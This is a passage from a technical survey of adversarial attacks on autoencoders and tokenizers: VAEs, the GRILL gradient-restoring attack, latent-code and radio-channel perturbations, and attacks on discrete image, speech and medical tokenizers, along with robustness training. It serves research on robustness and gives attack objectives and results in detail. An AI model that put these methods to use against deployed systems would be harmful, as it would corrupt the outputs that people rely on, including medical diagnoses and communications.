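These changes were also fairly large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the latent attack's typical change per pixel on MNIST was 0.105, or about 27 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise about as large as the attacks' changes had no significant effect on the reconstructions, so the damage came from the direction of the change and not just its size.

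### The trade-off between distortion and success

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the wrong label gets the highest score, but an autoencoder's output changes gradually, so there is no similar threshold for success. Camuto and colleagues suggest choosing a radius $r$ and calling a VAE robust to a given input perturbation if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within $r$ of the original one. The result then depends on the evaluator's choice of $r$.

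Tabacof and colleagues measured the whole trade-off instead of setting a threshold. For each of 25 pairs of images, they ran the attack with 100 values of $C$ and plotted the size of the change against the distance between the reconstruction and the target. The distance fell almost in proportion to the size of the change until the altered image's code matched the target's, after which larger changes brought the reconstruction no closer to the target. Changes as small as those that mislead classifiers left the reconstructions essentially the same. VAEs were slightly more resistant than plain autoencoders.

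They also attacked classifiers on the same data. As they had expected, the probability of the wrong class jumped suddenly at a certain amount of distortion. But the relationship was again nearly linear when they converted the probabilities to logits, the scores that a classifier's final layer turns into probabilities. A logit that rises steadily from −4 to 4 takes the probability from 2% to 98%, and about half of that increase happens between −1 and 1. So a classifier's logits respond to an attack much as an autoencoder's output does, but the final layer turns a modest shift in them into a complete change of answer. An attacker who wants to replace a whole image doesn't benefit from this amplification.

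Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, reduced the trade-off curve to a single number, the area under it. They scaled both axes to run from 0 to 1, where 1 on the horizontal axis is a change big enough to turn the original image directly into the target. The area is near 0 if a tiny change is enough for the reconstruction to reach the target, and near 1 if the reconstruction doesn't move towards the target however large the change. It is 0.5 if the reconstruction approaches the target at a steady rate as the change grows.

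They used 20 pairs of images from each of three datasets (MNIST, SVHN and celebrity faces) and 51 values of $C$ for each pair. The table shows the scores, multiplied by 100, for a simple VAE, a convolutional VAE, and DRAW, a VAE that builds up its image in steps (16 here). DRAW can also use an attention mechanism, which limits each step to a small window of the image.

| Model | Latent attack, all data | Output attack, all data | Latent attack, faces | Output attack, faces |
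|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | 25 | 27 | 31 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 | 28 | 24 |
| DRAW without attention | 75 | 26 | 81 | 29 |
| DRAW with attention | 95 | 47 | 97 | 40 |

On the two ordinary VAEs, the latent attack was better on average and the output attack was better on faces, as Kos and colleagues had also found. DRAW with attention was the most resistant model. No attack on any model reconstructed the target well without immediately visible changes to the input, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were harder to attack than classifiers. They did not attack any classifiers, so the measured comparison between autoencoders and classifiers is the one from 2016.

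That comparison covers only targeted attacks on small networks with small images. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) later ran targeted attacks on NVAE, a much larger VAE with many levels of latent variables. They matched only the top one to eight levels, which control broad features such as the direction a face is pointing, and not the levels that control fine detail. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the altered faces scored 0.97 to 0.99 against the originals, so the changes were close to invisible. The reconstructions of the altered faces scored only 0.25 to 0.46 against those of the originals.

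The reconstructions scored 0.42 to 0.65 against the target's reconstruction. They reproduced the target's hairstyle, smile and head angle, but were not exact copies. The test used only 45 altered images, but it shows that an attacker can substantially change the reconstruction without visibly damaging the input. Copying a chosen image exactly is still harder than producing a different face.

### Why a failed attack can look like robustness

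The DRAW results show how much a robustness score depends on the attack. Under the latent attack, DRAW without attention scored 75, three times the simple VAE's score. Under the output attack it scored 26, about the same as the simple VAE's 25 under its worst attack. Most of its apparent resistance came from the latent attack being poorly suited to it. Attention did help, since the version with attention scored 47 under the stronger output attack, but the latent attack alone would have made this version look almost immune.

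An attack can also fail because its gradient vanishes. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at the output by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian on the way back to the pixels. If a layer has a singular value of 0.001 in some direction, it shrinks that part of the gradient a thousandfold. Several such layers in a row can reduce it to almost zero.

In a purely linear network, this would be real protection, because a change in that direction would shrink by the same factor on its way to the output. Real networks are not linear, and a gradient only describes the network at the current point. Take an encoder with a gain of 8 and a decoder that acts like a soft switch:

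$$E(x)=8x,\qquad D(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(z-0.5)}}$$

At $x=0$ the output is about 0.00005 and its gradient with respect to $x$ is about 0.007. Raising the input by 0.1 moves the code to 0.8, past the switch, and the output rises to 0.998, whereas a linear estimate from the gradient gives a rise of only 0.0007. An attacker who follows the output gradient in small steps could therefore give up long before reaching the switch. The gradient of the code is 8 everywhere, so an attacker who tries to move the code gets there easily.

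An optimizer could rescale the tiny gradient if there were only one input variable, but with thousands of pixels, larger gradients in other directions can outweigh the useful one.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that this problem has made autoencoders look more robust than they are. They computed approximate singular values for the weights of individual layers in five autoencoders. A layer is ill-conditioned if its largest singular value is far greater than its smallest. NVAE had ill-conditioned layers throughout, while DiffAE, which uses a diffusion model as its decoder, had ill-conditioning mainly in the last layer of its encoder. The other three models had only mild imbalances. During ordinary attacks on NVAE and DiffAE, the gradients stayed clustered near zero.

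### The GRILL objective

Their attack, GRILL, measures the distortion at every layer. For a network with $n$ layers, let $\Delta_k$ be the distance between the outputs of layer $k$ for the altered image and for the original, and let $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ be the distance between the two reconstructions. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\Delta_{\text{out}}\cdot\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Delta_k$$

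Early layers are close to the pixels, so their gradients pass through few other layers and usually survive. Writing $S$ for the sum of the layer distortions, the gradient of the product is

$$S\,\nabla\Delta_{\text{out}}+\Delta_{\text{out}}\,\nabla S$$

If $\nabla\Delta_{\text{out}}$ shrinks towards zero, the term $\Delta_{\text{out}}\nabla S$ still provides a search direction for the attacker. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say that the output continues to influence the search because $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ scales this term.

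A sum, $\Delta_{\text{out}}+S$, would also provide a direction, but it adds the gradients at their raw sizes. Suppose the output distortion is 0.01 with gradient $(0.002,\,0)$, and the layer distortions add up to 5 with gradient $(0,\,1)$. The gradient of the sum is $(0.002,\,1)$, so the attacker moves almost entirely in the second direction and ignores the damage to the output. The gradient of the product is

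$$5\times(0.002,\,0)+0.01\times(0,\,1)=(0.01,\,0.01)$$

which gives both directions equal weight. The product compares relative gains. A step that raises the output distortion by 20% counts as much as one that raises the layer distortions by 20%, however small the output distortion is in absolute terms.

This advantage disappears if the output gradient is exactly zero, because the product's gradient is then $\nabla S$ times a number, which points the same way as the gradient of the sum. The scaling can still matter when the attacker looks for one pattern that works on many images, because batches with more output damage have more influence on the pattern. The product's gradient is zero at the unaltered image, where all distortions are zero, so GRILL starts from a small amount of random noise.

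In experiments, GRILL did more damage than an attack that maximized only the sum of the layer distortions, so the extra factor, $\Delta_{\text{out}}$, helps. The experiments don't show whether multiplying by $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ works better than adding it, because the sum tested left it out.

### Results on undefended models

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues looked for universal perturbations, single patterns that the attacker adds to every image. They measured the Euclidean distance between reconstructions over 2,000 images and compared GRILL with the strongest ordinary latent or output attack. $\beta$-VAE and TC-VAE are VAEs with extra penalties on the code, and MAE is an autoencoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

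| Model | Ill-conditioning | Maximum change per pixel | Extra distortion from GRILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Severe, in many layers | 0.025 to 0.05 | 38% to 57% |
| DiffAE | Severe, in the last encoder layer | 0.21 to 0.30 | 14% to 16% |
| TC-VAE | Mild | 0.04 to 0.07 | Up to 13% |
| $\beta$-VAE | Mild | 0.04 to 0.07 | About none |
| MAE | Mild | 0.05 to 0.09 | About none |

The pattern broadly supports the explanation, since the model with the most ill-conditioned layers gained the most and two of the well-conditioned models gained nothing. TC-VAE doesn't fit it, and the researchers suggest that GRILL may have benefits beyond restoring gradients. Five models are also too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause. On NVAE, the attack became steadily stronger as the researchers increased the share of layers in the sum from 30% to 100%. This is more direct evidence that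 the intermediate layers help the attack.

For NVAE and DiffAE, where running the decoder takes a lot of computation, the researchers compared GRILL only with the latent attack and ran both on the encoder alone. The factor $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ therefore presumably measured distortion at the end of the encoder, not in the reconstruction. They also did not compare the two largest gains with an ordinary output attack, which was much stronger than the latent attack on DRAW. GRILL used no more computation per step than the latent attack on NVAE and DiffAE.

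The perturbation budget for DiffAE was large. Even if its pixel values run from −1 to 1, each value could move by about 27 to 38 of the 255 steps in an image file, compared with two to four steps in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests. The NVAE result is more relevant to attacks that a person would not notice, because its budget was about a sixth to an eighth of DiffAE's. The gains on several models were larger when a defense was running.

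GRILL requires white-box access, which is less of a restriction when developers publish their autoencoders. An attacker who has computed a universal pattern can add it to new images without running the model again. GRILL also assumes a continuous latent code, so it does not extend directly to discrete tokenizers.

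## Perturbing the latent code directly

An attacker who can alter the latent code between the encoder and the decoder doesn't need to change the input. The attacker adds a chosen perturbation $\Delta z$ to the original code $z$, so the decoder receives $z+\Delta z$. In experiments on small image models, such changes made unsmiling faces smile and turned handwritten digits almost entirely black. On simulated radio links, they caused errors in about 20% of messages, compared with about 0.9% for random noise of the same power.

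### What changes when the attacker bypasses the encoder

An attacker who perturbs the input can reach only the codes that the encoder produces for images close to the original. Perturbing the latent code directly can move it in any direction, including to places where the encoder never puts an image. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, point out that a VAE's latent space can have holes where the training data were sparse, and that the decoder may produce invalid images there. The attacker also has no altered input image to disguise, so only an unusual code or an implausible output can reveal the attack.

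To perturb the code directly, an attacker has to write to the disk, cache or connection that stores or carries it. This is harder than in the scenario of Kos and colleagues, where the attacker only had to post a picture on a web page. If the code is an ordinary file, a digital signature would reveal any change. An analog radio link allows no such check on the signal itself, because noise alters it in every transmission.

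Some attacks perturb an autoencoder's codes to target another model. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the codes of Stable Diffusion's VAE to produce images that fool a separate classifier.

### Why code budgets are hard to compare

Pixel values have a fixed range, but codes have no natural unit, so the same perturbation budget can be large for one autoencoder and trivial for another. The number of dimensions matters too. A code drawn from a standard Gaussian prior has a typical length of about 3.2 if it has 10 numbers and 11.3 if it has 128. A Euclidean change of 1 is nearly a third of the shorter code's length but only an eleventh of the longer one's.

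The damage also depends on the decoder. If $G$ is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch any change in the code (its Lipschitz constant), then

$$\lVert D(z+\Delta z)-D(z)\rVert\le G\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert$$

Radio engineers avoid the scaling problem by limiting the attacker's power to a share of the signal's power. Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026), in *TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, studied a system that sends images by radio. They needed two limits on the attacker, one on the norm of the pixel changes for attacks on the image and one on the power ratio for attacks on the transmitted signal.

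### One vector that changes a smile

Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, considered an interceptor who wants the receiver to decode an image with a different meaning. They trained VAEs with 200-number codes on celebrity photographs labelled as smiling or not smiling. They then looked for one constant vector $\Delta z$ that would add a smile to almost any face in one direction and remove it in the other. The attacker minimizes

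$$\mathrm{BCE}(1-y,\;\tilde y)+\lVert\Delta z\rVert_p$$

where $y$ is the photograph's true label (0 or 1) and $\tilde y$ is a classifier's output for the decoded image. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is small if the classifier confidently gives the opposite label. The norm keeps the vector small. With $p=1$ the vector tends to be sparse, changing only a few numbers in the code. With $p=2$ it is dense, spreading the change over many numbers. Once the attacker has the vector, altering an intercepted code takes a single addition.

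Creswell and colleagues say that the attacker needs only the codes and a classifier's output, not the VAE's parameters. But minimizing this loss by ordinary gradient descent requires backpropagating through the classifier and the decoder, so an attacker without their weights would need substitute networks or a gradient-free search.

The dense vector worked well against a VAE that had already been trained. The classifier's average confidence that a face was smiling was 0.79 for ordinary reconstructions of smiling faces and 0.98 for unsmiling faces altered by the attack. Because the higher confidence might arouse suspicion, the researchers measured the gap between the two scores, where a smaller gap means a stealthier attack. They also tested attackers who could interfere with the VAE's training. Some learned the vector during training, and others also trained the VAE to produce images that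 are easy to classify.

| When the attacker learns the vector | Adding a smile, dense | Adding a smile, sparse | Removing a smile, dense | Removing a smile, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| During training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| During training, with a classification loss | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Neither kind of vector was consistently stealthier. The test set had only 100 photographs, so some of these differences may be noise.

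A defender could also inspect the codes. If each number in a code follows the standard Gaussian prior, 99.5% of values lie between −2.807 and 2.807. Adding 1 to a number puts it outside this range about 4% of the time, adding 2 about 20% of the time, and adding 5 about 98% of the time. Using this test, Creswell and colleagues judged that only two of their six vectors, both dense, would probably escape detection. A sparse vector is easier to detect because it has to make larger changes to fewer numbers. However, an untampered code of 200 numbers has one value outside the range on average, so a defender who rejected every code with a value outside it would reject about 63% of untampered codes.

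### Why adding worked better than multiplying

Creswell and colleagues also tried a multiplicative change, $z(1+\Delta z)$, which scales each number in the code, but it worked less well than addition. They attribute the success of addition to the nearly linear latent space of a VAE, where moving along a straight line between two codes changes one image smoothly into the other. If the step from "not smiling" to "smiling" is about the same for every face, one vector works for all of them.

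Suppose one number in the code is about 1 for unsmiling faces and 3 for smiling ones. Adding 2 creates a smile and subtracting 2 removes it. A single factor can't do both, since multiplying by 3 turns 1 into 3 but also 3 into 9. One factor can swap the two classes only if the number has opposite signs for them, such as −1 and 1, and the VAE's training doesn't ensure this. In preliminary tests, multiplication often made smiling faces smile more.

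### Searching for the worst code within a budget

Lu and Chen did not use labels or a constant vector. They searched separately for a damaging code for each image. Their attacks can be untargeted or targeted, like those on the input, but the budget now limits the change to the code. The untargeted attack solves

$$\max_{\lVert z-z_0\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert D(z)-D(z_0)\rVert^2$$

The targeted attack, with target image $x_t$, solves

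$$\min_{\lVert z-z_0\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert D(z)-x_t\rVert^2$$

Lu and Chen assume that the attacker can read the code and get the decoder's output for any code. Their search also uses the decoder's gradients, so in practice the attacker needs either the decoder's weights or enough queries to estimate the gradients.

They compared three VAEs that used different methods to keep the codes close to a Gaussian during training: the usual KL penalty, a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and the Shapiro–Wilk test of normality (SWT). The codes had 10 numbers for handwritten digits, 30 for clothing and 128 for faces.

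The reconstructions got worse on all three datasets as the budget grew. With an all-black target image and a budget of 1, the digits came out almost all black, though this is a fairly easy target because most of a digit image is already black. To compare models, Lu and Chen measured the area under the curve of a similarity score plotted against the budget, where a larger area means a more robust model. The three VAEs scored between 0.31 and 0.51 on digits but were almost identical on faces, at 0.433 to 0.438.

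The size of the budget is uncertain. Lu and Chen define it as a Euclidean distance, but their method steps along the sign of the gradient and then clips the result, which is the usual procedure for limiting each number in the code separately. If the clipping worked that way, a budget of 1 on a 10-number code would allow a change of length about 3.2, as long as a typical code, and the damage would be much less surprising.

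They also built deterministic versions of the MMD and SWT models, whose encoders output a code directly instead of a distribution. These were more robust than the corresponding VAEs, by 11% to 14% on digits but by about 1% or less on faces.

On digits, the models were less robust to changes in the code when trained with a stronger penalty that pushes each number in the code to represent a separate feature. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 50 lowered the similarity-based score by 12%. Earlier researchers had found that this penalty makes VAEs more robust to changes in the input. Both results may occur because the penalty packs the codes of different images more tightly into the latent space. A small change to the input would then move the code less, but a code change of fixed length would pass the codes of more images.

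### Training the decoder on damaged codes

Lu and Chen then tried to make a VAE more robust with latent adversarial training, which adds three steps to the ordinary update on each batch:

1. Encode the images and search for damaging codes within a budget of 0.05.
2. Decode those codes and measure the error against the original images.
3. Update the decoder, but not the encoder, to reduce that error.

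Lu and Chen tested the new model with targeted attacks. It was clearly more robust than the ordinary model on a perceptual measure. On structural similarity, it did better at small attack budgets but worse at larger ones, which Lu and Chen attribute to a training budget far smaller than that of the strongest attacks they tested. These scores measure how much the attacks degrade the output. Lu and Chen don't separately report how much the training degrades reconstructions of untampered codes.

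### Radio links with the code in the open

In an autoencoder-based radio link, the encoder is the transmitter, the decoder is the receiver, and the latent code is the signal that travels between them. Anyone nearby with a transmitter can add to it:

$$y=x+n+p$$

Here $x$ is the transmitted code, $n$ is the channel's random noise and $p$ is the attacker's signal. Many of these links send short messages instead of images. One common test system sends 4 bits as 7 complex numbers, which makes the code longer than the message and adds redundancy that protects against noise. The decoder chooses one of the 16 possible messages, and researchers measure the block error rate, the share of messages it gets wrong.

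The attacker does not know which message will be sent, so the same signal has to work against all of them. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) built such a signal over ten rounds. In each round, they picked a random message, found a small change that made the decoder misread it, and added that change to the signal, scaling the total back whenever it exceeded the allowed power. The final signal raised the block error rate by orders of magnitude and did more damage than random noise of equal power.

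*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this procedure with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps 100 candidate signals, scores each by how many messages it makes the decoder misread, and recombines and mutates the best ones over up to 250 generations. When the attacker knew the decoder's weights and transmitted at 63% of the signal's power, the block error rate reached about 20% at moderate noise levels, compared with about 0.9% for random noise.

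The search score greatly overstated the signals' error rates. In one test, the winning signals averaged an error rate of 68% during the search but 24% on fresh noise, because the search favours candidates that happen to be tested on noise that causes more errors.

An attacker who does not know the receiver can train substitute autoencoders for the same message length and channel, and rely on an attack built against them also working on the real receiver. Ho and colleagues built a signal against one network and tried it on four others at a quarter of the signal's power. The error rate rose from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.7%, and was highest for a receiver with a different type of architecture. They also combined the best signals from several substitutes into the direction they most had in common. This generally worked better with 10 substitutes than with 4, but using 14 added little.

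### Whether learned links are more fragile than classical ones

Sadeghi and Larsson found that the Hamming code, a classical error-correcting code, withstood their attack better than the autoencoder did. But they designed the attack using an autoencoder and did not test the Hamming code against an attack tailored to it.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, designed a separate attack for each kind of system and reached the opposite conclusion for images. To cause the same distortion, the attacker needed as much as 14 to 16 times more power against the learned link than against standard image compression with a modern error-correcting code. The attacker knew each system completely and could see the received signal.

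Their explanation rests on the decoder's stretch factor $G$. An added signal $s$ moves the output by at most $G\lVert s\rVert$. To raise the total squared error from $D_0$ to $D_1$, the attacker therefore needs power of at least

$$\lVert s\rVert^2\ge\frac{(\sqrt{D_1}-\sqrt{D_0})^2}{G^2}$$

In their image test, $D_1$ was about 97, or a typical pixel error of about 45 on a 0–255 scale. If $D_0$ is 3 and $G$ is 1, the attacker needs a power of at least 66, about 8.6% of the signal's total power of 768. If $G$ is 2, the minimum falls to about 2.1%. Training on a noisy channel keeps $G$ small, because a decoder that amplified small changes would also amplify the noise.

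Lu and Chen's results seem to suggest the opposite, since their autoencoders without random codes were slightly more robust than the VAEs. One difference is that a VAE's encoder sets its own noise level and can make it very small, while a radio channel adds noise that the transmitter cannot remove.

In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues also measure damage only by squared error, which captures how much an image changes but not whether its meaning changes. The smile experiment shows that an attacker can alter the meaning while the image still looks natural, so the comparison does not show how much power an attacker would need to replace one plausible image with another.

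### What remains untested on hardware

The evidence on radio links comes from simulations. Ho and colleagues' strongest attacker is perfectly synchronized with the transmitter, so each part of the attack signal lands on the matching part of the code. In a real attack, timing errors and poor knowledge of the channel could misalign or distort the attack signal. When they simulated fading, timing errors and frequency offsets, their attacks on unknown receivers still raised the error rate, but by less when the signal weakened a lot in transit. They leave tests with real transmitters to future work.

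Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Disruption*, simulated four attackers and four receivers with changing channels. Each attacker's signal also leaks to the other receivers, which could alert them, so a neural network sets the attackers' power to limit the leakage. The simulation deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the attackers know their channels and the receivers' positions. Jiang and colleagues call the attacks undetectable because the attacked signals stayed closer to the clean ones than they did under rival methods, but they did not test the attacks against a working detector.

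## Attacks on tokenizers with discrete codes

The rounding in a discrete tokenizer can erase a small change to the input, but an attacker can still change the tokens by pushing the latent vectors across the boundaries between codebook entries. In tests from 2026, changing each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 cut the accuracy of two systems built on image tokenizers from about 80% to below 1%. But changing nearly every token often did little harm, and the most damaging attacks moved the vectors far past the boundaries.

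### When rounding absorbs a change

If a codebook has the entries 0, 1 and 5 and the latent code is a single number, the boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring entries, at 0.5 and 3. A latent at 2 becomes 1, even after any shift smaller than 1. A latent at 0.45 becomes 0, but an upward shift of just over 0.05 changes its token.

If a tokenizer rounds each latent to the nearest integer, moving a latent from 0.45 to 0.55 flips its token from 0 to 1, and moving it from 0.45 to 3.5 flips the token from 0 to 4. Each counts as one flipped token, but the decoder's input changes by 1 in the first case and by 4 in the second. Rounding can also magnify a change near a boundary, as in the first case, where a shift of 0.1 in the latent became a shift of 1 in the code.

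With longer vectors, the distance from a latent $h$ to the boundary between its own entry $e_1$ and another entry $e_2$ is

$$\frac{\lVert h-e_2\rVert^2-\lVert h-e_1\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert e_1-e_2\rVert}$$

For the latent at 0.45, this gives $(0.3025-0.2025)/2=0.05$.

Spreading the entries further apart makes the boundaries harder to reach but discards more detail. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) measured this trade-off by rounding pixel values before classification. Nearly all pixels in MNIST digits are close to black or white, so rounding to two levels leaves most of them far from the boundary. This rounding raised a classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75%. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack only from 4% to 18% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95%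 to 38%. With sixteen levels, accuracy was 93% on unaltered images but only 7% under attack. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) describes the same pattern for software agents that act on quantized observations, where a larger codebook removes most of the protection.

Image tokenizers use large codebooks so they can reconstruct images in detail. TiTok, one of the tokenizers that Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked, has a codebook of 8,192 entries, and UniTok combines eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each.

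### Finding a way across the boundary

Some experiments show strong protection. In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) passed radio signals through a discrete autoencoder before classifying them by type. Under attack, the classifier's accuracy was about 33% without the autoencoder and over 95% with it. With a continuous VAE instead, accuracy was 54%. However, the attack they describe was computed on the classifier alone, so it was not designed to push signals across the boundaries between the autoencoder's codes.

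An attacker who does account for the rounding has to work around the codebook lookup, which has no usable gradient. The simplest way is the straight-through estimator used in training. Another is to replace the hard choice of entry with a weighted average during the search:

$$\tilde h=\sum_k w_k e_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{\exp(-\lVert h-e_k\rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-\lVert h-e_j\rVert^2/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the average favours the nearest entry. With the codebook {0, 1, 5} and $\tau=0.1$, a latent at 0.45 gives an average of 0.27, and a latent at 0.55 gives 0.73. The slope is about 3.9 at 0.45 but below 0.01 for a latent at 0.1, which is far from the boundary. The straight-through estimator uses a slope of 1 at both points, so it can't be used to identify which latents are close to flipping.

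Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compared the two methods on audio compressors that use a stack of codebooks. They placed the compressor in front of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Without a compressor, their attack raised Whisper's word error rate from 5% to 77%. An attack with straight-through gradients made one compressor with six codebooks look nearly immune, with an error rate of only 7%. The weighted average produced much higher error rates at small and medium numbers of codebooks. They used one temperature schedule throughout, so a better-tuned attack might raise error rates further.

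### Attacking the embedding before quantization

In February 2026, Bhagwatkar and colleagues avoided the problem by ignoring the codebook. Their attack pushes the encoder's vectors, or embeddings, as far as possible from where they started:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the embedding at position $i$ before quantization, and $T$ is the number of positions. The attack resembles the latent attacks on continuous autoencoders. It requires the encoder's weights, but not labels, the codebook or knowledge of the task. If the embeddings move far enough, the tokens change, and every system that uses them receives the wrong input.

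The attack was tested on UniTok, which can classify images by comparing them with text, and on FuseLIP, which feeds TiTok's tokens and text into a shared model. Stronger attacks, which use the correct answers and gradients from the whole system, were also tested. At a budget of 4/255, these reduced UniTok's average accuracy on three image collections from 84.1% to 0, and FuseLIP's average on two classification and two retrieval tasks from 77.3% to 0.6%.

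The label-free attack did almost as well on UniTok, cutting the same average to 1.4%. It was much weaker on FuseLIP, leaving 37.6% accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognized kinds of object, while the attack with labels left none. The tokenizer's weights alone are enough to ruin some systems, but an attacker with access to the rest of the system can do more.

The label-free attack can also be targeted, by altering an image to bring its embeddings closer to those of a chosen image. Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered a photograph of a train this way, and a language model that takes UniTok's tokens as input described a panda in a zoo. The attack needed no access to the language model, which has far more parameters than the tokenizer.

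An attacker may not need the weights of the tokenizer in use. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) altered recordings to shift their embeddings in three public speech encoders, along with a standard set of acoustic features. On English recordings of one speaker, the attack raised the word error rate of OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini-transcribe from 2.2% to 46.1% without access to that model. The alterations were audible, and listeners rated the sound quality at about 3 out of 5.

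### Label-free fine-tuning and its price

Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the same attack to train more robust tokenizers. For each training image:

1. Compute the embeddings with the original encoder and keep them as the target.
2. Run ten steps of the label-free attack against the encoder being trained.
3. Update that encoder so that the altered image's embeddings move towards the target.

The codebook, the decoder and any model that uses the tokens stay fixed, so the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining anything else. Its embedding does not have to match the target exactly, because any embedding in the same cell as the target gives the same token.

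The table shows average accuracy without an attack and under the strong attack with labels at 4/255. The first column is the budget of the attack in step 2.

| Training budget | UniTok, no attack | UniTok, attacked | FuseLIP, no attack | FuseLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 84.1% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 0.6% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 36.0% | 74.6% | 27.0% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 38.3% |
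| 12/255 | 72.8% | 51.5% | 68.1% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 40.6% |

Training at 8/255 lowers UniTok's accuracy without an attack by about six points and raises its accuracy under attack from zero to 50.1%. Training beyond 8/255 lowers accuracy without an attack further, with almost no gain under attack. These figures are averages, and results vary widely between datasets. On the full ImageNet collection, which has a thousand classes, training at 8/255 lowered accuracy without an attack from 67.3% to 58.3%, and accuracy under attack was only 23.6%.

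Training the tokenizer and a classifier together on labelled images gave better protection than label-free training on the task they were trained for. But without an attack, FuseLIP with that tokenizer had 15% and 32% accuracy on two retrieval tasks, compared with 58% and 60% with the label-free tokenizer. Label-free training also took less than half as long per image.

The measured robustness of these models depends heavily on the attack. UniTok trained at 8/255 lost essentially no accuracy under the label-free attack at 4/255, but the attack with labels cut its average accuracy from 77.8% to 50.1%. The attack with labels relied on straight-through gradients, which Prescott and colleagues found misleading for audio, so the remaining accuracy of the image tokenizers may also be an overestimate.

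### Damage to decoded images and to tokens

Some systems decode the tokens into an image and use that, while others read the tokens directly. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (November 2026), using chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesion images. They put one classifier after the decoder and trained a second, simple classifier on the quantized codes.

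Of the four tokenizers tested, VQ-16 has one learned codebook. UniTok and MedITok share a design with eight codebooks, but MedITok was trained on medical images. FSQ has no learned codebook and rounds each number in the encoder's output to one of several fixed levels.

One attack uses the diagnosis and backpropagates through the classifier, decoder, quantizer and encoder. The label-free attack uses only the tokenizer and pushes each embedding past its nearest boundary. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a diseased image above a healthy one, averaged over the three kinds of image. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most one of the 255 steps, or 2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1.

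| Tokenizer | Decoded image, no attack | Decoded image, attack with labels | Decoded image, label-free | Tokens, no attack | Tokens, attack with labels | Tokens, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

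The label-based attack reversed almost every diagnosis made from the decoded images, giving an AUC near 0, which means healthy images scored higher than diseased ones. The classifier that read the tokens lost some accuracy but kept an AUC of at least 0.74. The label-free attack barely affected diagnoses from decoded images but cut MedITok's token AUC from 0.919 to 0.239. It had a similar but milder effect on UniTok and changed neither AUC much for VQ-16 and FSQ.

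The attack with labels seems to damage mainly the part of the system whose gradient it follows. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked UniTok's classification directly, the predicted label changed, but the decoded image stayed close to the original and the model still classified that decoded image correctly. A tokenizer can therefore pass a test on one use and fail badly on another.

MedITok had the best token AUC without an attack and the worst under the label-free attack. Training on medical images did not make it safer than UniTok, although Loughzali and colleagues note that the two may differ in other aspects of their training.

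### Token flips and displacement

To test whether flipped tokens cause the damage, Loughzali and colleagues ran a control version of the label-free attack. The control also pushes each embedding towards the nearest boundary, but its objective gives no further reward once the token has flipped. In the earlier example, the control's objective is met at 0.55, while the full attack continues towards 3.5.

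On MedITok, the control flipped 99.3% of the tokens and the full attack flipped 98.6%. The control moved the embeddings by an average of 21.6, compared with 50.2 for the full attack. The AUC was 0.868 after the control and 0.239 after the full attack. The AUC gap was smaller on UniTok, with 0.886 after the control and 0.721 after the full attack.

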